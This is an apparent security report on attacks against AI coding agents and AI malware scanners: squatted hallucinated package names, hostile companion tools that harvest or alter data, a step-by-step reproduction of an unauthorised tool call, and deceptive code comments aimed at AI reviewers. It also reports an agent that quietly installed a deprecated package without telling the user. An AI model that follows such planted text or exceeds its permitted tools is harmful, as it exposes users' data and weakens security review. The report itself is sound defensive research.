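Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the team as Pandex and describes a separate test in which the team asked agents to build a project from a vendor's documentation. The request did not mention `llms.txt` or contain any hidden instruction. Two OpenAI models ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time.

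Some of these names came from faulty documentation rather than from models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* mentions outdated and incorrect documentation as well as hallucinated commands. People make such mistakes without AI. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following the documentation for MikroORM, a database library, to a package that did not exist. An attacker can register the name in either case, but a better model would prevent only the errors that models introduce.

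In one case, someone had already exploited such a mistake. The `llms.txt` file of Clerk, a company that provides login software, contained an `npx` command for an unregistered package. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) reports that an unknown person had registered the name and uploaded malware under it. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned the company. Clerk said that agents that had already installed the command from its own package were safe, but that others could have received the malware. The cause resembles the missing model folder in the previous section, because `npx` uses a local copy if it finds one and otherwise goes to the public registry. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports that it is not known whether the package infected anyone.

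### How a small error rate can produce many installations

A rough calculation helps explain what makes a name worth registering:

expected installations = requests × chance of the registered name × chance of installation without a check

The second factor is how often a model produces a name that the attacker owns, since other invented names don't help the attacker. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names appeared about 26 times each on average, or roughly once in 7,700 responses. The first row of the table below uses that rate, and everything else in the table is hypothetical.

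| Hypothetical case | Requests | Chance of the registered name | Chance of unchecked installation | Expected installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared package name, all kinds of coding questions | 10,000,000 | 1 in 7,700 | 10% | About 130 |
| One newly popular repository, no search | 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 1,000 |
| The same repository, with a search in nine of ten requests | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 |

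The repository yields more installations from far fewer requests because everyone asks for the same thing. The last row assumes that a search always finds the right owner, which is too optimistic. An installation may also do no damage, for instance if the agent runs in a sandbox without access to anything valuable.

### Searching before fetching

In repository tests by Spira and colleagues, Cursor CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, was far more likely to name the right repository if it searched the web before trying to clone it. It gave the right name in 93.4% of the 939 runs with a search, but in only 4 of the 442 runs without one. The researchers did not assign searches at random, so other differences between the runs could have contributed. However, in a test on recent repositories with a single model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the answer was always right after a search and always wrong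 without one.

Agents don't search consistently. When Spira and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to clone a repository, it searched in 99% of runs and got 12% wrong. When they asked it to print the command for cloning the same repositories, it searched in 2% of runs and got 98% wrong. They therefore suggest building the search into the tool that fetches repositories, so that the model can't skip it.

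Requiring a search does not always prevent errors. Gemini searched in every run for one repository whose name clashed with another project's, and was still wrong in 55% of them. An agent may also ignore what it finds. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports a session in which an agent looked up a package on npm, learned that its owners had deprecated it, and installed it anyway without telling the user. In the Clerk case, a search for the official instructions would have led the agent to the bad command.

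### Checking that a package exists

An existence check confirms that a package is in the registry before it is installed. This catches names that nobody has registered, but trying to install those would have produced an error anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, the check passes. `react-codeshift` would have failed an existence check on 13 January 2026 and passed one after Eriksen registered the name the next day.

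In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) studied invented package names in small models that developers can run on their own computers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 300 programming requests, many of them designed to provoke invented names, and passed its failures to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Their detector first looked up each package on PyPI. If the package existed, a classifier then judged whether it looked suspicious. Of the 179 package mentions the detector flagged, 90 used names that were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have missed them.

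Raj and Sahu did not audit the packages behind the 90 flags, and some may be legitimate small projects, so the flags should not be counted as 90 attacks. In 36 cases the name was `pil`, the import name of Pillow. Installing `pil` is still a mistake, because the installer fetches whatever package is registered under that name, but the mistake is not evidence that anyone registered the name maliciously.

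The classifier also has limits as a safeguard. It relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub, and a simple rule based on those two facts did about as well. An attacker can add a GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against malicious packages made to look legitimate. New legitimate packages also tend to look suspicious.

Using a second model did not help much either. The larger Llama model produced clean code in only 14 of the 85 cases that the smaller one had failed, and it often invented the same names. A model from another family might do better, but it would probably still repeat some of the errors, given Churilov's 104 shared names.

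Eriksen advises people who write skills to confirm that a package exists and that the expected publisher owns it. Checking the publisher is more useful because it still works after an attacker has taken the name, provided that the information about the publisher comes from somewhere other than the attacker's own page.

### Registering names first or delaying new packages

Defenders can register an invented name before an attacker does, as Eriksen did with `react-codeshift`. Registries can act on a larger scale by blocking names, which would work best for those that many models share. In Churilov's sample, blocking all 104 such names would have covered about 42% of the mentions of invented names. The other 58% were spread over more than 2,000 names.

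Blocking is harder for repositories because new projects become popular all the time. For each recent repository that Spira and colleagues studied, the most common wrong name an attacker could target made up only 9% to 35% of the wrong answers. They also suggest that GitHub could forbid different owners from using the same repository name. That would stop much of the squatting, but it would also disrupt the ordinary practice of keeping a copy of a project under its original name.

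Software companies can protect their own documentation more easily. If a company owns an npm scope and uses the full scoped name in every command, a mistake after the slash causes an error because outsiders can't publish under that scope.

Another option is to refuse any package less than, say, two weeks old. This gives registries and security companies time to find malware before it reaches most users. Churilov, Spira and colleagues, and Raj and Sahu did not test such a delay, so its value here is inferred. It should stop an attacker who registers a name and hopes for quick installations. But an attacker can publish something harmless, wait out the delay and add the malicious code in an update, so the rule has to cover new versions as well as new packages. A slopsquatter loses little by waiting, since models keep suggesting the same names. The delay would also hold up urgent security fixes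 unless someone can approve exceptions.

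## Calls to the wrong tool

A package can pass all of those checks and still give an agent a harmful tool. After installation, the model selects when to use the tool based mostly on the name and description that the tool's author wrote.

### How a model chooses

As in the earlier Codex example, the harness lists the available tools in the prompt and runs the one the model names. Each entry describes a tool, its arguments and the format of its results, as Xie, Luo and colleagues explain in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System* (2025).

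Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, a study from the NDSS security conference of February 2026, define a tool as t = (d, f, arg), where d is its description, f its code and arg its arguments. If S is the agent's current context and D the set of all descriptions, each step has two parts:

chosen tools = select(S, D)

result = exec(chosen tools, S)

The code f isn't used until the second line. The model chooses a tool without seeing this code, so it can't notice that a function does more than it is described as doing. Reading the code might not help, because many tools just pass the request to a remote server.

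### Hostile helpers

Li and colleagues studied an attack they call cross-tool harvesting and polluting. The attacker publishes a tool that looks like a useful companion to a popular one. If a developer adds both to an agent, the model tends to call the companion just before or just after the popular tool. The companion can then collect data from the task (harvesting) or change it (polluting).

One of their examples uses a Yahoo Finance news tool that accepts only stock tickers, such as AAPL for Apple. The researchers wrote a second tool that converts company names to tickers. GPT-4o-mini could supply the tickers itself, but it called the converter anyway. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents' tendency to use outside information over what the model learned in training, which may be out of date.

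Attackers can exploit an awkward input format in a similar way. A YouTube search tool for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, takes the search terms and the number of results as one comma-separated string. The researchers' companion tool builds that string, but its server can replace the search terms when they mention a particular election candidate. The YouTube tool then returns real results for the altered search. A companion tool that runs afterwards can change the results themselves. The researchers' "validator" for financial data, for example, raised the reported stock prices by 10%.

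Tools in these frameworks can't read the agent's memory, so harvesting relies on the model to supply the data. The attacker adds an argument to the tool and describes what belongs in it, and the model fills it in. For example, the researchers wrote a tool that takes the user's current address as an argument, supposedly to check a location against it. Whenever the address was in the agent's context, the model passed it on.

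### The test of 66 real tools

To find out how many tools an attacker could target this way, Li and colleagues built an automated tester called Chord. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and a second framework, LlamaIndex, and kept the 66 they could set up without paying or building a complicated environment.

For each of the 66 tools, Chord used GPT-4o to write sample requests and two malicious tools, one to run before the original tool and one to run after it. It tried each malicious tool on five requests, restarting the agent each time. If fewer than three attempts succeeded, Chord rewrote the malicious tool's description and tried again. It then tested whether the malicious tool could harvest or pollute data.

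| Framework | Tools tested | Companion called | Data harvested | Data polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| LlamaIndex | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Both | 66 | 50 (76%) | 48 (73%) | 45 (68%) |

(The paper rounds the first two percentages down to 75% and 72%. Its introduction also presents the last two as shares of the 50 hijacked tools, but the counts show that they are shares of all 66.)

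A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, in either position. That threshold is low, but many tools far exceeded it. Among the hijacked tools in each framework, the median success rate was 100% when the companion ran first. When it ran afterwards, the median was 60% in LangChain and 80% in LlamaIndex. Polluting was less reliable, and it worked in two or more rounds on only about half of the vulnerable LangChain and LlamaIndex tools.

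The data at risk included medical searches, home addresses, file paths, shell commands and the contents of documents. Chord could also alter data on stock prices and company accounts. In one run, an altered ticker symbol changed a request about Netflix into one about Nike, which could be costly if the agent were placing trades.

These results all assume that the hostile companion is already among the agent's tools. Li and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers often import tools in bundles and the community repositories have little security review, but they did not measure how often it happens. A popular tool can also count as "vulnerable" without having a bug. Its author could remove some openings, for instance by accepting a company name or using two separate arguments instead of one string, but a companion described as explaining error messages can be paired with almost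 any tool.

The result also depends on the model. When the researchers reused the LangChain companions with other models, the success rate for companions that ran first fell from 75.2% with GPT-4o to 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout often called both tools at once or produced invalid calls, so its lower rate seems to reflect errors in calling tools more than resistance to the attack. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the study has no results for the leading models of 2026.

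### Similar names and flattering descriptions

An attacker can also try to replace a genuine tool with a hostile one. Li and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 a Google search tool and a hostile search tool described as optimised for fast responses. The model chose the hostile tool for all 30 test queries. They then used an automated method to find persuasive wording and tested the results against 18 tools with four models. The models usually chose the rewritten tool more than half of the time, though GPT-4o-mini never chose it over Jina Search or You Search. The researchers think this is because those two tools' descriptions already contained persuasive wording.

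Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such attacks on ten models in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They took 304 working tools from a platform for MCP servers, made 405 hostile versions, and combined these with 65 user tasks into 2,000 test cases. The tools actually ran, and the researchers judged success by what had changed, such as a phone number in a file. The average success rate across 12 types of attack was 40.35%.

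The researchers imitated a name collision by adding the suffix "v1" to the genuine tool's name. They tested this only with a false error message from the hostile tool, which told the agent to carry out a harmful step before it could get its result. An attack therefore succeeded only if the agent chose the wrong tool and then obeyed the message. The table compares this test with three related ones. In the first column, the genuine tool was absent, so the agent did not have to choose between tools.

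| Model | False error only | Similar name, false error | Promotional description, false error | Promotional description, extra argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 15.0% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.1% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% | 16.3% | 18.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 35.0% | 62.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.9% | 6.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
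| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.3% | 13.8% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.9% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.9% | 15.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 86.3% |
| Average | 39.2% | 14.6% | 30.4% | 42.5% |

Using a similar name was the weakest of the 12 attacks, with an average success rate of 14.6%. Adding one line of praise to the start of the description, with the same false error, worked about twice as often. DeepSeek-V3.1 acted on the false error in 85.3% of cases when it had no alternative, but the similar-name attack succeeded in only 13.8%, probably because the model called the genuine tool most of the time.

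GPT-5's score of zero for similar names doesn't show that it chose the right tool. The model almost never obeyed false errors, so the test would have recorded a failed attack even if it had chosen the wrong tool every time. The last column is a better indication of its choices. There, the hostile tool only had an extra argument for the name of the language model the agent was using, and GPT-5 chose the tool and filled in the argument in 86.3% of cases.

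A model's name is less sensitive than an address or password, so these rates may not apply to such data. Even so, the extra argument was the most successful attack when Zhang and colleagues tested it alone, at 76.5% on average, and Li and colleagues used the same technique to harvest more sensitive data.

Both studies conclude that more capable models tend to be easier to attack. In one fairly clean comparison, Zhang and colleagues turned on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3 8B. The model completed more user tasks (65.0%, up from 51.2%), but attacks also succeeded more often (57.1%, up from 47.2%). This is partly because most of these attacks require the agent to use tools competently. The pattern has exceptions. GPT-5 completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1 (84% against 86%), but attacks on it succeeded much less often (37% against 61%).

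### A call to a tool that was never on the list

In all of these cases the agent had permission to use the hostile tool. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) shows that a model can also call a tool that nobody offered it. Czapla noticed this in solveit, a programming environment where users choose which Python functions the model may use. Claude 4.5 called a function he had not given it, and the call worked, adding a note to his document.

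Czapla, whose article the AI company Answer.AI published in February 2026, reproduced the problem with two functions:

1. The developer permits one tool, `read_url`, and the prompt describes only that tool. Another function, `read_secret`, exists in the same Python environment.
2. The user mentions importing some tools and tells the model that it can use `read_secret`. The system prompt makes this plausible, because it states that tools the user imports become available.
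3. The user asks the model to run `read_secret`. Claude Opus 4.6 produces a call with that name and makes up a name for the argument.
4. Anthropic's service passes the call to the harness without comparing it with the list of permitted tools.
5. The harness looks for a function called `read_secret` in the Python environment, finds it and runs it.

Czapla had to switch off a safeguard in his software library for the last step to work. A harness with this check compares `read_secret` with the permitted list, which contains only `read_url`, and returns an error instead of running anything. When he tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model apologised and explained that it had only `read_url`.

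When a model calls the wrong tool, the function already exists and the harness can reach it, whereas an invented package name is harmless until someone registers it. With GitHub's MCP server, Czapla permitted only a tool for listing issues, but Claude Opus 4.6 called another that returned his email address.

It is hard to tell how often this would happen in practice. Czapla reports that models refuse such requests almost every time. Adding one exclamation mark to his message brought back the refusal, and renaming the imported module then made the call work again. Gemini and Grok models made unauthorised calls only after he gave them a fake history in which an earlier call had succeeded. In every example the request came from the user, so he did not show that a stranger could trigger the call through a web page. He argues that such an attack is the real danger, because developers often protect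 secrets by keeping them away from any agent that reads untrusted text. If the harness runs any tool the model names, that separation exists only in the prompt.

OpenAI's models behaved differently because OpenAI uses structured decoding, which restricts the model's output to calls that fit the permitted tools. When Czapla gave GPT-5.2 the same fake history, it could not call the forbidden tool, so in one run it repeatedly fetched example.com until it ran out of calls. Those calls were valid but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic's version of structured decoding allowed at most 20 tools when Czapla tried it, and with 15 tools it took about a minute to prepare.

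### What the fixes can and cannot catch

Of the usual fixes, only checking each call against the permitted list reliably stops invalid calls. The check takes a few lines of code, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the prompt was. The harness has to use the current session's list rather than the set of all functions it can find. Czapla reported the problem to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and wants AI companies to check tool names on their side as well.

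The check can't catch a hostile companion, because the developer put that tool on the list. The call has a valid name and correctly formed arguments, but it serves the attacker. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and the remaining fixes address only parts of it.

Unique identifiers, such as tool names prefixed with the server's name, prevent the harness from confusing two tools that are both called `search`, but the model can still choose the wrong one. The similar names in MCP Security Bench were already unique, since each had a suffix that the genuine name lacked. An identifier that includes a verified publisher would at least give a person reviewing the call something to check.

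Pinning a description means recording the approved text and refusing to load the tool if the text changes. A signature shows who wrote the text. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested these measures, but pinning should block one trick that Li and colleagues demonstrated. Their tool had a harmless description when a reviewer looked at it, but fetched a more forceful one from the attacker's server when the agent started. Pinning would not detect an attack through the ticker converter, because its description was accurate from the start and the attacker can change what the server does without changing the description. A valid signature on that description would show only that the attacker wrote it.

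Separate credentials limit what a tool can reach by itself. If `read_secret` had needed a password that Czapla's session lacked, the call would have failed even without a check on names. But a harvesting tool doesn't need access to the user's accounts, because the model passes it the data as an argument.

The nearest test of this involved IsolateGPT, a research system that runs tools in separate compartments and asks the user before sharing one tool's data with another. Li and colleagues gave it a hostile tool that supposedly added tax and tips to taxi fares. In all ten trials, GPT-4o planned to call the hostile tool right after the genuine fare tool. The user could still refuse to share the data, but the request would look reasonable, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them.

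Software that tries to judge whether a valid call is appropriate has not done much better. Li and colleagues tested a filter that removes unnecessary data from arguments, using ten of the tools they had hijacked. Companions that ran first harvested data in 54.9% of attempts with the filter and 49.4% without it. The difference is probably noise in such a small test, but the filter showed no sign of protecting the data, since what was stolen was relevant to the task. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise risky tool use lowered the average attack rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of user tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%.

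A shorter list of tools may be the most practical protection against hostile companions. LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools so that the agent can choose among them, but someone has to vet each extra tool. The developer should choose which tools to include, because a model can be misled at this stage too. When Li and colleagues had a model remove unnecessary tools before each task, it filtered out some hostile companions but sometimes removed the genuine tool as well. Describing the companion as "necessary" was enough to get it past the filter.

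## Code comments that tell AI malware scanners a script is safe

An AI malware scanner reads a script's code, unlike an agent that sees only a tool's description, but whoever wrote the script can try to mislead the scanner through comments. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a case that the company's threat team found in March 2026 while investigating a surge of scripts that relayed VPN and proxy traffic through Workers, the small programs that customers run on Cloudflare's network. One script contained thousands of lines of comments in several languages telling AI code reviewers that it was a legitimate private project doing routine work.

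The JavaScript engine skips comments when it runs a script, but a language model receives them along with the code, so they can affect its verdict. If the model mistakes a comment for an instruction, it may follow it (a later section looks at why this happens). A comment can also serve as false evidence. Honest comments often contain facts that a reviewer needs and can't find in the file, for example that another part of the program has already checked a value, and a model that uses such comments can be misled by false ones.

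### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare measured the effect on 100 malicious or abusive scripts that its production rules had already caught. About half were phishing pages and a third were proxies. The team inserted between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments at random points in each script and asked seven models whether the result was malicious. In its report, Cloudflare does not name the models but calls three of them "frontier" and the other four, which are faster and cheaper, "non-frontier".

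The table shows the share of scripts that each model labelled malicious. The comments were in English except in the last four columns.

| Model | No comments | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 Estonian | 1,000 Chinese | 1,000 Russian | 1,000 Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% | 65% | 69% | 69% | 67% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% | 72% | 79% | 75% | 79% |
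| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% | 69% | 74% | 78% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% | 85% | 89% | 86% | 84% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% | 73% | 69% | 82% | 79% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% | 66% | 71% | 75% | 68% |

Twenty comments helped the attacker a great deal against non-frontier 1 and slightly against non-frontier 3. The average detection rate for the six models other than non-frontier 1 rose from 64.3% to 67.5%. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they did with none, apparently because so much repetition looked suspicious.

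Comment language made the largest difference for non-frontier 3, which caught 14 percentage points more scripts with Russian comments than with English ones. Frontier 2's detection rates for Chinese and Arabic comments were within one percentage point of its rate for English, although Cloudflare reports that the model was biased against Chinese and Arabic.

The report gives a total of 18,400 calls, but 23 versions of 100 scripts and seven models would make 16,100. Eight models would fit both the larger total and the 789 valid answers reported for scripts without added comments. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the broad results, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

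### Comment share and file size

Cloudflare's main claim is that a few comments can nudge a model towards a harmless verdict, while too many reveal the attack. The average detection rate was 67.3% without added comments and 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. It rose to 77.0% for shares of 1–10%, and to about 98–99% once comments exceeded a quarter of the file.

Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 malicious scripts. At a detection rate of 67.3% it misses 327 of them, and at 53.3% it misses 467. A drop of 14 percentage points therefore means 140 more missed scripts, an increase of 43%. (Techzine reports that detection "nearly halves", but the detection rate itself falls by only about a fifth.)

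These extra misses may have little to do with the comments, because a fixed number of comments takes up a smaller share of a larger file. If each comment took 200 bytes, adding 20 of them to an original 50 KB script would make them about 7% of the file, but only 0.1% of a 4 MB script. With 1,000 comments, the shares would be 80% and about 5%. The group with the smallest share of comments must therefore contain many large files, and the group with the largest share must consist mainly of small ones.

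File size makes an enormous difference even without any added comments:

| Script size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting these rates by the number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% with no comments and 66.9% with 20. In the example above, the scanner would miss 332 scripts without the comments and 331 with them.

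The report gives results by comment share and by file size separately, but doesn't compare different comment shares among files of similar size. File size alone could produce the whole drop to 53.3%. Scripts under 3 MB had an average detection rate of 91% without comments, so a group's average would fall to 53.3% if about half of its scripts, instead of a third, were over 3 MB. That mix is plausible for the group with the fewest comments relative to size. Similarly, the 99% rate for the group with the highest comment share may mostly show that models are good at catching small malicious scripts.

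Comments may still have a small effect of their own. When Cloudflare added 20 comments, detection fell by about 5 points among the largest scripts and rose by about 5 points among the smallest. The larger fall in the 500 KB–1 MB group is based on only three scripts.

The result for non-frontier 1 is harder to dismiss, because the model was given the same scripts in each condition and the share it flagged fell from 90% to 67%. But the 90% is odd, because to reach it the model must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 scripts over 3 MB, and it could have received no more than about an eighth of any of them. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, held only 376 KB. Perhaps the model tended to call almost any script malicious, and the comments weakened that tendency.

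Cloudflare did not include any harmless scripts, so its study has no false positive rate. A scanner that labelled every file malicious would have scored 100%. The models had high detection rates for heavily commented malicious scripts, but they might flag harmless scripts with as many comments just as often.

The 12–18% detection rate for large files is also hard to interpret. The largest context window in the study held 2.8 MB, so no model could process all of a script over 3 MB. Cloudflare cut the code to fit and may sometimes have removed the malicious lines. The company argues that models also miss malicious lines when there are only a few among thousands of lines of library code, even if the whole file fits. That is plausible, but results grouped by file size can't separate this effect from the effect of the cuts.

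### Malware that addresses the scanner

Attackers had tried this before Cloudflare's discovery. The Hacker News (2025) describes `eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2`, an npm package disguised as an extension of a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. It contained a sentence that was never executed, written to make an AI reader forget what it knew and accept the code as tested and legitimate. The package had 18,988 downloads and was still available in December 2025.

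There is no sign that the sentence kept the package on npm. A public database of malicious packages had listed it since February 2024 (OSV, *MAL-2024-1019*, 2024). It stayed on npm for almost two years after that, so the problem seems to have been a failure to act on the warning. Koi, the security company that analysed the text, says its own scanner looks for attempts to manipulate AI scanners.

The Hades malware campaign of 2026 instead used text on a forbidden subject to provoke a refusal, as described at the start of this report. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that a refusal is normally the safe outcome, but here it leaves the malware unexamined. Moving the text to the end of the file would not help a scanner that submits the whole file at once, because the model's safety filter considers it all together.

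A scanner can therefore fail without calling a file safe. Cloudflare also found that, with 1,000 comments, frontier 1 and frontier 3 sometimes returned refusals or garbled text. Zscaler recommends escalating any file that a scanner refuses to analyse and never clearing it. This is easy to implement because the program around the model only has to treat a missing verdict as a failed check.

### Fixed comments and tailored ones

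Most research on misleading comments concerns vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) rather than malware. The tasks are similar enough for the results to be useful, though a reviewer looking for a programming mistake doesn't have to judge the author's intentions.

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that misleading comments had almost no effect on whether models detected vulnerabilities. He wrote 100 short programs with one vulnerability each and tested eight models on them, with and without comments that cited invented security reviews or outside protections. With the comments, detection changed by anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of 5, and no change was statistically significant. More elaborate comments at first seemed to raise detection because Thornton had tried them only on the first 30 programs, which happened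 to be easier.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) studied an attacker who can query the detector and rewrite the comment after each failure. They had a coding agent write functions that contained a null-pointer dereference, an error in which a program tries to use an empty memory address. The functions had to compile and pass any tests the project had. After the detector found the error, the attacking model read the detector's explanation and wrote a comment that addressed the specific problem it described with a false claim about code elsewhere. The model could try ten styles of comment and revise each up to five times.

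Across 125 functions, the attack reversed between 91.2% and 100% of the correct verdicts, depending on the detector. A fixed comment stating that the variable was not null reversed only 2.6% to 17.3%. With the five most useful styles, about 30 queries were enough to reverse roughly 90% or more of the correct verdicts on every detector.

Comments written as a step-by-step security analysis worked best, succeeding in 81.1% of cases after refinement. Invented reports from analysis tools succeeded in 70% to 74%. Invented test results succeeded in only 46.4%, and one detector's output included the reasoning that passing tests might not cover every real situation. Wu and Nita-Rotaru call the underlying weakness a "comment trust prior", meaning that detectors give too much weight to plausible safety claims they can't check.

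Their four detectors ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small models based on Qwen, all weak by the standards of late 2026. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, though, with two review products that real projects use, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They proposed changes that would reintroduce 33 known vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Standard claims of authority or correctness in the description and comments failed in almost every test and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. But when a model revised the text after each rejection, the reviewers eventually approved 32 of the 33 changes, for less than $2 per attempt.

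When the researchers repeated the reviews of approved changes, Claude Code accepted them again in 76% of runs and CodeRabbit in 66%. But an attacker needs only one approval, and can test the attack on a private copy of the project first.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) contrasts Thornton's null result with the large effects in the other studies. Most of that disagreement disappears when fixed and tailored comments are considered separately. Thornton explicitly excluded attackers who adapt, and the fixed text in the other two experiments also did poorly. Cloudflare inserted generic safety claims at random places, so its results are weak evidence of what a patient attacker could achieve against the same models.

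### When a model becomes less willing to flag anything

A model's detection rate can fall even when the model is still as good at telling good code from bad. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. They kept the code the same and changed what the prompt said about the code's author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier scan.

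All eight models responded to at least some of these cues. With LLaMA 3.3, describing a function as already marked vulnerable instead of safe raised detection by 40.9 points and false positives by 44.6 points. The model flagged more functions of both kinds and was no better at telling them apart. In the tests that changed the author, between 49% and 55% of the functions the models flagged were actually vulnerable, which is about what random guessing would achieve because half of all functions in the set were vulnerable.

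The direction of the effect also varied. GPT-5.2 found fewer vulnerabilities when told that an earlier scan had marked the code vulnerable. The cue about the author's reputation changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts in both directions, which partly explains why it appeared to have almost no effect overall.

Alexopoulos and colleagues saw a similar shift in a separate experiment on whole files. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of vulnerable files and 96.8% of files whose vulnerability had been repaired. When the prompt asserted that the vulnerability was absent, those rates fell to 3.6% and 2.0%. Some flags on repaired files were not false positives, because they pointed to other real bugs. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on vulnerable files fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%.

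In both experiments, the researchers put the cue in the request to the model, where an attacker usually can't write. Shahriar and colleagues then tested a more realistic attack that forged commit information and an earlier scan report. It made the models miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected, and telling them to ignore such information did not stop the attack.

### Removing comments

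Cloudflare recommends stripping comments before the scan and calls this "trivial but highly effective", but its report includes no test of it. Judging by its figures, stripping should have helped the model labelled "non-frontier 1", but it would probably have removed a useful warning for the five models that became more suspicious at 1,000 comments.

In Thornton's test, stripping comments raised detection for Claude Opus 4.6 from 94.0% to 96.9% but lowered it for DeepSeek Chat from 93.0% to 89.0%. He concludes that weaker models lose helpful context and advises against stripping. The evidence for this is weak, because DeepSeek's detection rate on the same code without comments was also 89.0%, and its apparent improvement with misleading comments was not statistically significant. The comments he stripped were also misleading, so the result does not show how removing accurate comments would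 affect detection.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared several ways to limit the influence of comments without discarding them all. The table shows how often the tailored attack succeeded, counting versions the attacker revised after encountering the defence.

| Detector | No defence | Warning not to trust comments | Separate analysis without comments first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% |
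| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

The warning helped only Vul-RAG. Detectors often acknowledged the warning but still relied on the comment. Analysing the code first without its comments worked completely for VulnLLM-R, but hardly at all for VulTrial, in which several models debate the verdict. One of those models is assigned to defend the code, and it could use the false comment to overturn the earlier analysis.

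A filter that removed only claims the visible code could not support did better, with fewer than 3% of the attacks getting past it on any detector. This result is probably too favourable, because the test reused comments from the earlier attacks and did not let the attacker revise them to get past the filter.

Removing the persuasive text also worked for Alexopoulos and colleagues. They first deleted the description of each approved change and, if the change was still approved, deleted the commit message and comments too. The reviewers then rejected 28 of the 32 changes. The other four had passed even without persuasive text.

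These results favour basing the main verdict on code with its comments removed, and checking the comments separately. Ordinary code rarely needs a sentence telling an AI reviewer what to conclude, so finding one is a good reason to investigate further. It shouldn't be treated as proof of malice by itself, because many projects now contain legitimate instructions for coding agents. This check would also miss the most effective comments in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests, which look like technical documentation and need not mention a reviewer. A program that strips only comments would leave the same sentence in place if an attacker stored it in an unused string.

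### Large bundles

If the malicious part of a script lies outside the context window, removing comments won't make it visible to the model. Cloudflare suggests prioritizing functional code and separating a customer's own code from standard libraries. A scanner could do this by comparing each library with its published version and sending only the differences to the model. It must also report any code it left out, so nobody mistakes a partial scan for a complete one.

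Splitting the file into pieces ensures that the model receives everything, but it makes false positives more likely. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 26% of harmless files split into 30 pieces. Splitting may also separate lines that are suspicious only in combination. Attackers can exploit this weakness by dividing their code between packages. According to Tom's Hardware, the Hades campaign sometimes put the malware in one package and the program that loads it in another that developers commonly install with the first.

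### Static and behavioural checks

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can ignore comments. Alexopoulos and colleagues' one failed attack shows that even a simple rule can help. The attack's code change restored a call to `eval()`, a function that runs text as code, and CodeRabbit kept flagging the call through ten rounds of revised arguments.

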